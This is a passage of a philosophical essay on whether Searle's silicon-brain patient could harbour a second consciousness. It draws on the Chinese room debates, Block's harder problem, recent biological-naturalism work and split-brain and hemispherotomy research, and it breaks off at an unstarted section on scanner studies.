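Cole's questions would work less well on Searle's patient, because the silicon voice would give the same answers as the patient about height, breakfast and political opinions. Their answers would differ on only a few topics, such as whether the speaker can see. The evidence for two people would be a disagreement about the present, and the doctors would hear only the voice's answers.

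### Memorising the rules

Searle answers the systems reply by putting the whole system inside the person. He imagines memorising the rules and symbols, doing all the calculations in his head and working outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Everything in the system is now in him, so he argues that the system cannot understand Chinese either.

But a part of a person can do things that the whole person cannot. In a 2002 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Few cricketers could solve them on paper. Copeland argues that something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not.

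In the year Searle's paper came out, the computer scientist John McCarthy distinguished the person who has memorised the rules from the process he carries out. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) calls the person Mr Hyde and the process Dr Jekyll. Hyde does not understand Chinese, but Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Stevenson's novel the two seem to take turns with one body, whereas here Hyde runs the program that specifies Jekyll. McCarthy's later *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) compares the man to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Cole and Ned Block also thought the result would resemble multiple personality, with two people in one head.

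Cole used another thought experiment to show why the person's ignorance might not matter. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew when its neighbours were squirting neurotransmitters at it. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their combined activity produced somebody who understood English, even though it produces Cole, who does.

Searle had anticipated the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are nothing alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle". He wrote that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that the man can fool native speakers, and that whether this is good enough evidence is what is in dispute. He added that if processing inputs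 by a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

Searle is right that good answers alone do not establish a second mind. But when he describes what the Chinese subsystem knows, he describes what the man knows while following the rules. A second mind would know different things, so Searle's description assumes that there isn't one.

The same disagreement ran through *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), a published electronic discussion. The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that Searle begged the question, since the theory he was attacking predicts a higher-level mind that the rule-follower cannot see. Perlis said someone could follow rules about pixels and motors that amounted to brilliant chess without knowing that chess was involved. The psychologist Stevan Harnad denied that this would be chess, because nobody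 would be playing it. He accepted that it was logically possible for memorising the rules to create a second conscious mind to which Searle had no access, but he found it wildly implausible. He said people develop multiple personalities after things like childhood abuse, not after learning a lot of symbols.

That defence helps Searle more with the Chinese room than with the silicon brain. He uses the room to attack a theory about what programs do, and an implausible consequence is a fair reason to doubt a theory. But he says the silicon case is about what is logically possible, and Harnad grants that a hidden second mind is logically possible.

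### The exchange of 1982

Searle and Dennett argued about the room in *The New York Review of Books* in June 1982. Searle had reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology in which Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter reprinted his paper with a critical commentary. The commentary misquoted Searle as mocking the idea that a person with "a few slips of paper" could understand Chinese, when he had written "bits of paper". Dennett apologised for the error, but thought that Searle's own phrase also made the system sound too small. He suggested imagining a person combined with the Library of Congress and its staff. The claim, he wrote, was that the whole system had powers that its parts lacked, just as a person can enjoy a pizza though no part of the person does. Nobody was claiming that the paper gave the person new powers.

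Searle answered that he had never denied that wholes can have properties their parts lack, as water is liquid though its molecules are not. His objection was that neither the person nor the larger system had any way of attaching meanings to the symbols, and that making the system bigger did not help. To support this, he repeated the memorising story, in which he infers from the man's failure to understand that the system could not understand either. Dennett's complaint was therefore more justified than Searle claimed.

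The letters also contain an early form of the silicon-brain thought experiment. Dennett reported that Searle had conceded in conversation that a program running on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate the brain's "control powers" and so direct a human body in everything it did. Searle still held that such a body might have no mind. Dennett thought it would have one, because anything with all the brain's control powers would be a working artificial brain. Searle saw nothing absurd in two systems behaving alike when only one had mental states. He wrote that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed. This shows that different mechanisms can have the same effects, but a critic could accept that and still think the brain and the chip would both produce a mind.

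In the 1982 version, the brain has already gone, so nobody is fading away or listening to a voice. Searle and Dennett dispute only whether the body has a mind, not whose mind it would be. Dennett was also making a stronger claim than he would in 1993. Searle ridiculed the idea that a properly programmed system of beer cans must feel thirsty or prefer Proust to Balzac, and contrasted it with the weaker idea that the system might, for all we know, have mental states. The 1993 objection needs only the weaker idea, so Searle's beer-can argument doesn't answer it.

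### Doing the work and overhearing it

The two stories differ in what the narrator does and in what the narrator could know.

| | Chinese room | Second variation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | A healthy English speaker who knows no Chinese | The original subject, whose experience is shrinking |
| What produces the words | The narrator, following rules | The chips |
| Does the narrator cause the outputs? | Yes, all of them, without knowing what they mean | No, and the narrator wants to say something else |
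| What the narrator knows | Every step of the process, but not the meaning of the words | The meaning of the words, but not the process |
| If the narrator stops | The answers stop | The body goes on talking |

The most important difference is that Searle carries out the process in the room himself, while his patient only overhears the result. Searle can at least say that he has examined everything the system does and found no understanding, though his critics think he was looking at the wrong level. The patient can't examine what the chips do, so even a reader who is convinced by the version in which Searle memorises the rules has no equivalent reason to rule out a second consciousness in the chips.

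The narrator's role also affects how strange a second mind would be. Perlis says that the two minds in the room would not run in parallel, since the first one's hard work would be making the second happen. The physicist Roger Penrose, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it very implausible that a person's rule-following could produce an understanding that "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness". Dennett's newcomer does not need the patient's help, and it clearly impinges on the patient by taking over the voice. If the surgeons have built a separate controller to bypass the brain, that device is a place to look for the second mind.

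Hayes describes a case halfway between the two. He thinks a man consciously following rules is no more running the program than a programmer who works through code with a pencil. But if the rules became so ingrained that they ran by themselves, they would need the man's jaw, hearing and attention, so he would fall into a kind of coma while something else used his body, as a spirit is supposed to use a medium. Hayes wonders whether, if someone asked in Chinese what was in the left trouser pocket, the hand would move down to check without the man knowing why. Searle's patient is in much the same position, except that the patient is awake.

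The two cases also differ in what Searle stipulates. He most likely stipulates that nobody is conscious at the end of the second variation, but in the Chinese room he stipulates only that he himself knows no Chinese. He presents the absence of any other understanding in the room as something the example shows, so he cannot answer the virtual mind reply by appealing to a stipulation.

### Does one second mind commit you to the other?

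Someone who accepts the virtual mind reply may accept only that Searle has failed to rule out a second mind in the room. If their reason is that introspection cannot detect another person's thoughts, they must say the same about the patient in the silicon-brain case. They must then leave open the possibility that the patient's silicon brain has a new consciousness, though they need not believe that it does.

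Others accept the bolder claim that the right program creates a mind, but this does not commit them to a second mind in the silicon brain. Searle stipulates what the chips make the body do, and they might do it by looking up responses in an enormous table, which is not the kind of program these people think creates a mind. If the chips instead copy the brain neuron by neuron, there may be a mind, but it may be the patient's own.

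A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by combining the two thought experiments. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that work by radio. Without Otto or the surgeons knowing, Searle operates the artificial neurons from the Chinese room. When a light shows that one has been stimulated, he works valves and switches according to a program until that neuron releases its neurotransmitters. As the disease advances, Searle does more and more of the work of Otto's brain. He does not see what Otto sees, but this is no reason to think that Otto has gone blind. A believer in virtual minds would probably say that the story has two minds, Searle's and Otto's, and that neither is new.

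Chalmers holds roughly this combination of views. He thinks we might regard the Chinese room as two mental systems in the same physical space, with the operator's experiences arising from one organisation and the Chinese speaker's from another. But he thinks a patient would survive as the same person if surgeons gradually replaced their neurons.

A second mind in the room might also understand Chinese without being conscious. Harnad mentions, but rejects, the suggestion that understanding could go on inside Searle as an unconscious process. Someone who accepted it could say that the silicon brain also understands the doctors' question about the red object, and still favour the no-consciousness reading, on which nobody experiences anything.

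Believing in a second mind in the silicon brain does not require believing in one in the Chinese room either. Hayes could accept the first and deny the second, because on his view nothing in the room is running the program. Searle could do the same, because he could accept that chips with the brain's causal powers are conscious without accepting that a rulebook is. But anyone who takes this position must reject the second mind in the room for a reason such as Searle's or Hayes's. They cannot argue that the room's operator would have noticed it, because they already accept that the patient could not find the second mind in the silicon brain by introspection.

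## Why might no outside science detect a second consciousness?

Dennett argues that if Searle is right about what consciousness is, nobody could find out whether the silicon brain contains a second consciousness. He writes that it would be enormously important whether the patient's body had one consciousness or two. Yet neither neurophysiology, even combined with a "siliconology" of the chips, nor the patient's own point of view could help answer the question. Dennett blames Searle's first-person ontology, because everybody except the second consciousness itself would have to look for its experiences indirectly, and he thinks Searle has left them no way to do so.

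### What could the doctors check?

Suppose the original subject has gone, the body is still talking, and doctors want to know whether anyone is conscious. They could first test its behaviour, but Searle stipulates that this has not changed, so the body will pass any test of memory, attention or wit that the patient would have passed. Good conversation is normally a sign of a mind, but here it would be the same whether or not anyone was conscious.

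The original patient could not have helped outside scientists either. Even if the patient had somehow got a message out while fading, the patient would have reported only being blind and finding the voice under unfamiliar control, which is consistent with there being a second consciousness or none.

A second consciousness, if there is one, knows that it is conscious. But when it tells the doctors so, it says the same words the chips would have made the mouth say without it. It would not say that it was new, because it would believe it was the patient. If there is no second consciousness, no one in the skull could notice its absence.

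Measurements of the neurons would show which cells had died and what the others were doing. They might establish that the original subject's consciousness had ended, but that is true on both readings. The engineers could also record every voltage in the chips and trace the doctors' question from the ear to the muscles of the mouth. But the voltages are the same on the new-consciousness reading, where some of this activity causes experience as well as speech, and on the no-consciousness reading, where it causes only speech.

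Searle thinks physical processes cause consciousness, so if two patients have identical chips in the same state, either both sets of chips should cause consciousness or neither should, but the doctors don't know which. They could list many differences between two chip designs without learning whether either design causes consciousness.

Probability theory gives a compact way to put this. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that there is a newcomer, $Z$ the hypothesis that nobody is conscious, and $E$ everything the doctors observe. Then

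$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(Z \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid Z)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(Z)}.$$

If both hypotheses predict the same observations, the likelihood ratio equals 1, and the doctors end with the same odds they started with. Doctors who disagreed before the operation about how likely conscious silicon was have no reason to change their minds afterward.

Dennett slightly overstates his case when he says science could shed no light at all. Measurements could show whether the chips copy the brain's organisation or look up responses in an enormous table, which would matter a great deal to someone with a theory about which kinds of organisation produce consciousness. But the doctors would need grounds for accepting that theory, and they could not get them from this patient.

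### How Searle knows that his dog is conscious

Searle rejects the assumption that behaviour is our only evidence of other minds. He also thinks third-person tests cannot fully reveal some facts. His example is birds, some of which navigate by detecting the earth's magnetic field. If such a bird consciously feels a surge of magnetism, just as it feels the wind against its body, Searle has no idea what that would be like, and he thinks standard tests could not reveal its exact quality. He still thinks it is an empirical fact whether the bird has this experience, meaning a fact about how the world happens to be.

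Searle thinks we can often learn about another being's consciousness indirectly. He is completely convinced that his dog is conscious, and the dog's behaviour is only part of the reason. He can also see that the dog has skin, eyes and ears, and that these play much the same causal role in the dog as his own do in him. If you pinch its skin, for example, the dog reacts as a pinched animal should. He relies on the rough principle, which people use throughout science and daily life, that the same causes have the same effects and similar causes have similar effects.

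The principle can even reveal differences in experience that don't show in behaviour. Philosophers have long worried that some people might see green where others see red, though everyone uses the colour words in the same way. Searle replies that neurophysiologists might find people whose red and green receptors were reversed, and connected to the rest of the visual system in a way that gave overwhelming evidence of different experiences. If they found no such people, we would have solid evidence that colours look much the same to everyone with normal colour vision. Searle jokes about the "breathtaking irresponsibility" of textbooks that describe how cats see colour without first solving the problem of other cats' minds.

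To explain how we might tell whether animals less like us, such as fleas and snails, are conscious, Searle imagines that scientists have discovered a factor $x$ in the human nervous system. When they remove $x$, a person immediately becomes unconscious, and when they restore it, consciousness returns. They find $x$ in monkeys and dogs but not in amoebae. Searle thinks that if they also found it in snakes but not in mites, they could reasonably conclude that snakes were conscious and mites had only simple automatic responses. He expects the real neurophysiology to be much messier, with many different forms, but the example is meant to show that objective methods can discover subjective facts.

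### Why the method stalls at silicon

Searle can judge that a dog is conscious without knowing exactly what makes it so, because dogs resemble people in so many ways. They have the same kinds of organs, made of the same kinds of cells, which function in much the same way. Whichever of these similarities matters for consciousness, the dog probably has it. The silicon patient resembles a healthy person in some respects but not others, so the doctors would have to know which respects matter, and they were supposed to learn this from factor $x$.

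But scientists might not be able to identify $x$. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau supposes that researchers have found a physical property, $P$, that people's brains have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. There will also be a structural property, $S$, which is the causal pattern that $P$ produces, described without mentioning what the parts are made of. In ordinary human beings, $P$ and $S$ are always present or absent together. If the researchers remove $P$ and the pain stops, they have also removed $S$, so either could be $x$.

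The difference matters for silicon, which could have $S$ without $P$. If $S$ causes pain, chips with that structure would cause pain too, but if $P$ causes it, we have no such reason to expect pain from the chips.

To separate the two properties in a human being, Papineau imagines a patient whose damaged pain mechanisms have been replaced by a silicon prosthesis with the same structure. Researchers prick the patient with a pin and ask whether it hurts. The patient says "yes", but the structure guarantees that answer whether or not there is any pain. The experiment is a small version of Searle's operation and fails as a test for the same reason.

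The chips in the second variation might also lack $S$, since Searle requires them to match only the brain's input-output functions. If so, the doctors could not argue from similar causes that a second consciousness exists. They could not rule one out either, because Searle says that his method gives "sufficient but not necessary conditions" for attributing mental states. He is quite confident that his table, his fountain pen and his tape recorder are unconscious, but he admits that no one can prove it.

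That admission is in tension with the story about the mites. The lack of $x$ shows that they are unconscious only if $x is necessary for consciousness, which Searle simply assumes. Evidence from people could show that creatures built like us need $x$, but not that every conscious thing does, just as a petrol car's failure to run without petrol doesn't show that an electric car can't move.

Searle hopes that a better theory will go further. In *The Scientific Study of Consciousness*, Ananth quotes a passage in which Searle compares the brain with the heart. Once we understand how the heart contracts, we see that the blood must flow. A theory that explained consciousness in the same way might show which features of neurons cause it, and engineers could then check whether their chips had those features. This would answer Dennett, but Searle calls it speculation.

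### Block's harder problem

*The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (Block, 2002) turns the difficulty into a general argument. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why a brain state is the basis of one particular experience rather than another or none. Block's harder problem is how we could have good grounds for judging whether a creature was conscious if it worked like us but was physically quite different.

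His example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Block supposes that Data matches people in all the causal relations that common sense recognises among mental states, stimuli and behaviour. For example, Data has a state that plays the role of pain, and it makes him moan in the circumstances in which pain would make a person moan. Beneath that level, his silicon machinery works on different principles from a brain. He is therefore less like us than the neuron-by-neuron copy that Chalmers calls a functional isomorph. The argument then runs as follows:

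1. We have no reason to think that a being like Data is impossible.
2. His functional likeness to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it. If his "pain" turned out to depend on the kind of process that unconsciously regulates a gland in human beings, the reason would be much weaker.
3. The mere fact that he is made of something else does not give us rational grounds for believing that he is unconscious.
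4. We have no idea what evidence would give us such grounds, in either direction.

Block calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", meaning that we have no grounds for deciding whether Data is conscious and no conception of what such grounds would be. He admits that he has not derived this claim from anything else, hopes that readers will find it obvious, and says that the difficulty may be temporary. He addresses the argument to people who, like Searle and himself, think that consciousness is real, that no functional analysis captures it, and that it probably has a physical nature.

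Searle told Block in conversation that the question was still empirical, because if he were the device, he would know from the first-person point of view whether he was conscious. Block replies that this does not make the claim testable in any ordinary sense. Similarly, a second consciousness in the silicon patient would know that it was conscious, but the doctors could not use its private knowledge to detect it.

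Our experiences help to cause our behaviour, but Data's behaving as we do would not show that he has experiences too, because the same effects can have different causes. Block compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one with electricity and the other with a fluid in pipes. The fluid is essential to the second machine, but that is no reason to look for fluid in the first. Connecting a person's brain to Data's would not settle the matter either. If the person seemed to see through Data's eyes, Block says, their own brain might be supplying whatever Data's lacked.

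The philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that behaviour matters only as evidence that a creature is physically like us. We have no doubt that babies are conscious, though they function very differently from adults, and we are confident that a paralysed person with advanced Alzheimer's disease still has sensations. We would be less confident that a robot was conscious, even if it behaved exactly like a baby. McLaughlin says that when we learn Data is made of silicon, we lose our evidence and should conclude that he is not conscious. By the same reasoning, the doctors should accept the no-consciousness reading.

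Block answers that consciousness may have a physical basis that Data shares. It might consist in the functional organisation itself, or it might have one basis in neurons and a quite different one in silicon. He doesn't see how anyone could find out that either view is true, but he has no evidence that either is false. I think Block's argument is stronger, because McLaughlin's examples of babies and paralysed patients show that having a human brain can be enough for us to attribute consciousness, but not that a creature without one must be unconscious. Searle's fountain pen example leaves the same gap.

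### Can an objective science study subjective states?

In *Consciousness*, a review article for neuroscientists, Searle (2000) defends the scientific study of consciousness by separating two senses of "objective" and "subjective". The first concerns knowledge. "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds" is objective because people can settle whether it is true regardless of how they feel about Clinton, while "Bill Clinton is a good president" is subjective. The second concerns existence. Pains are subjective in this sense because they exist only when somebody feels them. Searle argues that scientists can have objective knowledge of things whose existence is subjective, and points out that any neurology textbook discusses the causes and treatment of pain.

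This is a good answer to people who think the subjectivity of consciousness puts it beyond science altogether, but it is less helpful in the case of the silicon patient. Whether the chips support a second consciousness does not depend on the doctors' attitudes, just as Clinton's weight does not. But the doctors have no way to settle the question, and Searle's definition of objective knowledge requires that they be able to. A patient with back pain is a much easier case, since the doctor has a similar body and good reason to trust what the patient says.

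In his 1992 book, Searle wrote that the irreducibility of consciousness "has no untoward scientific consequences whatever". Dennett thinks Searle could say this only by ignoring what follows from the second variation, in which a scientist could know everything about the neurons and chips without knowing how many minds were present.

Dennett also gives a less exotic example, in which neurophysiologists say that one state of a spider's nervous system represents the position of a fly and another represents the best route to it. By Searle's connection principle, these descriptions can be literally true only if the states could be conscious. The scientists may be describing real mental states if spiders are conscious, but otherwise they are using a metaphor, and Dennett asks how they are supposed to know which.

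Searle could accept these limits and reply that scientists can still study pain in people or colour vision in cats. That seems right, but the limits still mean that irreducibility hinders science somewhat after all, most of all in studying the creatures least like us. Ananth argues more broadly that Searle is asking for a revolution in how scientists study the mind and has given them little reason to join it. The change looks smaller in Searle's example of pain, since neurologists already ask patients what they feel and look for the causes in the nervous system.

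### Dennett's alternative

Dennett calls his method heterophenomenology, the study of another subject's experience from the third-person point of view. An investigator records what subjects say and do, and interprets it as an account of how things seem to them. The investigator then tries to explain why they give that account, without assuming it is accurate. If someone reports a vivid image, for example, the explanation might or might not involve anything like a picture in the brain. In his 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett said he had not invented the method and that every scientist working on consciousness relied on it.

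Investigators using heterophenomenology on the silicon patient would start with the voice's reports that it sees a red object and remembers going to school, then explain those reports by what happens in the chips. Searle would say they had still not found out whether anyone was conscious. Dennett thinks a complete investigation of this kind could, in principle, cover everything there is to know about a subject. If he is right, there would be no further fact about a second consciousness for the investigators to miss.

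The original subject is harder to find with this method. After a bypass, the investigators would hear only the cheerful voice, so they would have to find the patient's cry for help in the activity of the living tissue. Dennett can allow this, because any competent observer could take the measurements. But the investigators would have to interpret the measurements without hearing the patient confirm that they were right.

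Searle replied in 1995 that Dennett's method changes the subject from conscious feelings to outward behaviour. He had asked his readers to pinch their forearms and notice the pain. He argued that people can't be wrong about whether they are conscious, because if it consciously seems to you that you are conscious, then you are. This is persuasive about your own pain, but it doesn't help the doctors, who hear a voice say "ouch" and want to know whether anyone is conscious of anything.

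### If nobody can detect it, is there a fact?

In the same exchange, Searle accused Dennett of verificationism, which he described as the view that nothing exists unless scientific methods can verify it. He thought Dennett had combined this view with the assumption that scientific methods must be third-person, and so had concluded that private feelings do not exist.

The charge has some basis in Dennett's 1993 review, where he accepts that human investigators could, in principle, know and understand every fact in the universe. If so, a second consciousness that no investigator could ever detect seems impossible.

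But the step is less simple than it looks. Let $N$ mean that there is a newcomer, and let $K(p)$ mean that investigators could in principle know that $p$. If every fact is knowable, then

$$N \Rightarrow K(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \neg N \Rightarrow K(\neg N).$$

Suppose investigators could never know whether there is a second consciousness. Verificationists hold that any truth can be known. On their view, if investigators could never know that there is a second consciousness, then there is none. But if investigators could never know that there is none, then it is false that there is none, which is a contradiction. Verificationists therefore cannot use the lack of evidence to show that there is no second consciousness. They must say either that investigators could find out after all, or that the question has no definite answer.

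Dennett says investigators could detect a second consciousness. He thinks it would be undetectable only if consciousness were what Searle says it is, and he treats this as a reason to reject Searle's account. That argument does not depend on verificationism. Someone can accept that some facts may be undiscoverable and still think a theory has a serious disadvantage if it makes such important facts undiscoverable. But because some facts may be undiscoverable, this disadvantage does not prove that Searle is wrong.

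Papineau thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether a silicon double of a human being is in pain, or even whether it is conscious. He says it would be a verificationist mistake to infer this from our inability to find out. His argument is instead about what our words refer to. We formed our concept of pain by keeping track of human experiences, and in human beings the physical property $P$ and the structural property $S$ always occur together, so nothing we have done with the concept determines which of them it refers to.

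Papineau borrows a comparison from Block. An Arctic people had a traditional word for whale oil, and then traders brought a petroleum product that looked the same and had the same use. The old word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a particular substance. The way people had used the word probably didn't settle which it meant. Papineau thinks the silicon case feels different only because we find it so hard to stop thinking of pain as something beyond any material property.

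Block had already answered this sort of proposal. The Arctic speakers could introduce a new word for anything that looks and works like whale oil, and no puzzle would remain, but if we introduce a new word for consciousness, we can still ask whether the android's state feels the same as ours. This question is hard to drop because Papineau himself concedes that the silicon double definitely feels however it feels, and that only our description of it is vague. Someone about to have the operation would want to know whether a pinprick afterwards would hurt anybody, and would not be satisfied to hear that it depends on how people use the word "hurt".

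Other philosophers have also resisted Papineau's conclusion. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) finds several problems in the version of the argument in his book *Thinking About Consciousness*. Balog, in *Hard, Harder, Hardest*, agrees that a human experience may go along with several states, one found only in human brains, another also found in fish, and a third that robots could share. The "hardest problem", as she calls it, is to explain how a concept could refer to just one of these states if everything is physical. She thinks physicalists can explain this, and that the supposed indeterminacy is a misconception. If she is right, there is a fact about the silicon patient, though we may never be able to discover it.

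### The biological naturalism debate of 2025 and 2026

The question of whether material matters has returned with the debate over conscious machines. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation is not sufficient for consciousness and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) traces his position to Searle's 1992 book. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the idea this way: the function of consciousness is to regulate a precarious body that must keep itself in existence, so a conscious being must have "skin in the game".

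Searle thought consciousness required the right causal powers, not life itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that his view could count as a kind of functionalism, because another material might in principle have those powers. The silicon patient is a hard case for a theory that ties consciousness to life, because the chips are not alive but regulate a living body that will die if they fail. Defenders of such a theory would have to say whether that is enough or whether the controller must itself be alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

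In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask which versions of biological naturalism anyone could test. According to the version they call Type A, chips could do all the brain's information processing, but consciousness would arise only if living tissue did it. They imagine a chip that takes over the work of a brain region crucial for consciousness. The patient still insists on being conscious and gives the same answers in every experiment. A Type A theorist would say that the patient's consciousness has changed or disappeared, but no experiment could support this, because experiments on consciousness ultimately depend on what subjects report or do. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that Type A is scientifically inert, though they allow that it could be true.

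Their argument also limits what functionalists can claim, because the same reports cannot confirm that the chip has preserved consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) attributes a similar point to recent work by Block, who contrasts the biological "meat" with the computational role it plays and argues that introspection alone does not settle which is crucial for consciousness.

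On Type B, living tissue matters because it can process information in ways that chips cannot. This version is testable, but its defenders must show both that some kind of processing is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet shown both for the same kind of processing. For instance, experiments have linked consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their dendrites, the branches that receive input, but have not shown that machines can't do the same.

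A successful Type B theory would give the doctors a specific kind of processing to look for. If that processing were also necessary for normal behaviour, Searle's second variation could not happen, because the patient's behaviour would change as the chips went in. If the chips could produce the behaviour without it, the doctors could check whether it was missing. Its absence would support the no-consciousness reading only if they had reason to think that consciousness in general, not just human consciousness, required it. Klatzmann and Doerig make the same distinction with arithmetic, since people need a working brain to add two numbers but a calculator does not.

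## What have real brains and proposed tests shown?

Neurologists already look for consciousness that human patients cannot report. They study people whose hemispheres can no longer exchange information normally, hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the nervous system, and patients who cannot respond at the bedside but follow instructions in a brain scanner. They have made progress because they can compare the brain tissue in these cases with similar tissue in people who can describe their experience.

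### Split brains

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to relieve severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere deals with the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. After the operation, if the word "hot" appears on a patient's left and "dog" on the right, the patient may say "dog" but draw a fire with the left hand, never combining the words into "hotdog".

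In his 2000 review article, Searle wrote that such patients seem to have "two conscious minds inside one skull". He took their anatomy and behaviour as evidence of two centres of consciousness that communicate imperfectly. He also held that a conscious state is unified by definition, and that if you try to imagine yours broken into 17 parts, you are really imagining 17 centres of consciousness. So Searle could not have answered Dennett by saying that one head can contain only one subject.

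The newest evidence comes from Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, who tested four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them but had left about a centimetre at the back in a man known as BT. In most of the tasks, one version needed only one hemisphere and another needed both. The researchers subtracted the proportion of correct answers on the two-hemisphere version from the proportion on the one-hemisphere version:

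$$D = p_{\text{one}} - p_{\text{both}}.$$

The score ranges from near 0, when information passes freely between the hemispheres, to near 1, when hardly any passes. In one task, the researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to show where. One woman, TJ, was right 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the same hand, but only 4 times out of 30 when she had to show the matching place on the other hand, so her score was about 0.87. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there, although that hand had located every touch. The other two patients with complete cuts also failed to match touches across their hands.

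BT got 10 out of 10 on both versions of the touch task and showed no disconnection on any other task. Bekir and colleagues had expected him to do well only on visual tasks, because anatomists associate the surviving part of his corpus callosum with vision. They tested him about six years after his operation and suggest that his brain had reorganised around the remaining fibres.

The study was small, and the researchers sometimes stopped a task after two or three attempts to avoid upsetting a patient. One patient with a complete cut did well with both hands on the block puzzles and on spoken instructions, perhaps because of practice or because both his hemispheres had the necessary skills. More importantly for the silicon brain, the tasks measure whether information crosses between hemispheres, not how many subjects there are. Two subjects who shared enough information could do as well as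 BT, and a single subject with patchy access to their own perceptions might do as badly as TJ.

Yair Pinto's group had reported that patients with complete cuts could respond with either hand to things on either side, and argued that control of action stays unified. Bekir and colleagues found no such unity. They suspect that the earlier patients were cross-cueing, with one hemisphere picking up hints from what the other makes the body do. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Visual integration across fixation* that automatic processes split while conscious ones remain unified. *Split-Brain*, a collective review from 2020, concluded that the evidence could not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two, and that the answer might lie in between. Bekir's results strengthen the case that complete surgery disrupts communication between the hemispheres, but they don't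 settle how many consciousnesses a patient has.

Split-brain patients can draw with the left hand something they say they did not see, and this conflict is the main reason to suspect a second mind. In Searle's second variation, however, the chips control speech and both hands, so nothing the body does could contradict what the patient says.

### A hemisphere cut off from the body

Hemispherotomy, another treatment for epilepsy, leaves some brain tissue unable to communicate. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, and the rest of the brain, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply intact. The patient, usually a child, wakes up and relies on the other hemisphere. The isolated tissue receives no sensory input, except smell in some cases, and cannot control any muscles. Some researchers have asked whether it might be an "island of awareness"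 with dreamlike experiences.

The first evidence came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues studied two children. Activity in their isolated hemispheres was still organised into networks, and a computer classifier matched it with activity in patients who show only slight signs of awareness. A later study of more patients found that all the usual resting networks had survived, including one that is active when healthy people daydream. The researchers took this as a possible sign of an island of awareness. But these networks can also persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

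Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. They compared recordings of ten awake children from before surgery with others made between about 7 and 35 months afterwards. Seven of the children had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three those of a large area at the back of one. The researchers measured how steeply the power of the signal, $P$, falls as its frequency, $f$, rises:

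$$\log P(f) \approx a + \beta \log f.$$

The slope $\beta$ is normally negative, and it becomes more negative when slow waves dominate. Earlier studies had found that it tracks the level of consciousness in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. They had also found that it stays near waking values in people who are conscious but cannot respond, such as those dreaming under ketamine anaesthesia.

After surgery, the slope was more negative on the isolated side in all ten children. Colombo and colleagues compared the values with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a recording. Values from the connected hemispheres resembled those of wakefulness, while values from the isolated ones fell between those of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep. The children watched cartoons and stayed awake throughout, so only the isolated side of the brain seemed to be in a sleep-like state.

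Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated hemisphere is probably absent or reduced. Slow waves reflect brief periods when neurons fall silent, interrupting the complex exchanges that many researchers think consciousness requires. But the conclusion is provisional. When researchers wake people from the deepest stage of sleep, about 30 per cent report an experience, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. The isolated hemispheres also had smaller and longer waves than sleeping ones, and lacked the short bursts of faster activity called spindles. The tissue was already diseased before it was isolated, and scalp recordings can miss small areas that are more active. Colombo and colleagues suggest recording from inside the brain, or stimulating the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring the response. Where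 the smell pathway survives, researchers could also test whether the isolated hemisphere distinguishes familiar odours from unfamiliar ones.

These findings suggest a problem for surgeons who tried to build Searle's second variation by bypassing the brain with a separate silicon controller. They would have to disconnect the living tissue from the muscles while preserving the signals from deeper structures that keep the cortex awake. Without those signals, the cortex might drift into slow waves, and the horrified listener Searle imagines would not exist. If the cortex stayed awake, an EEG could give doctors some evidence that the original subject was still conscious.

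### Patients who answer in a scanner

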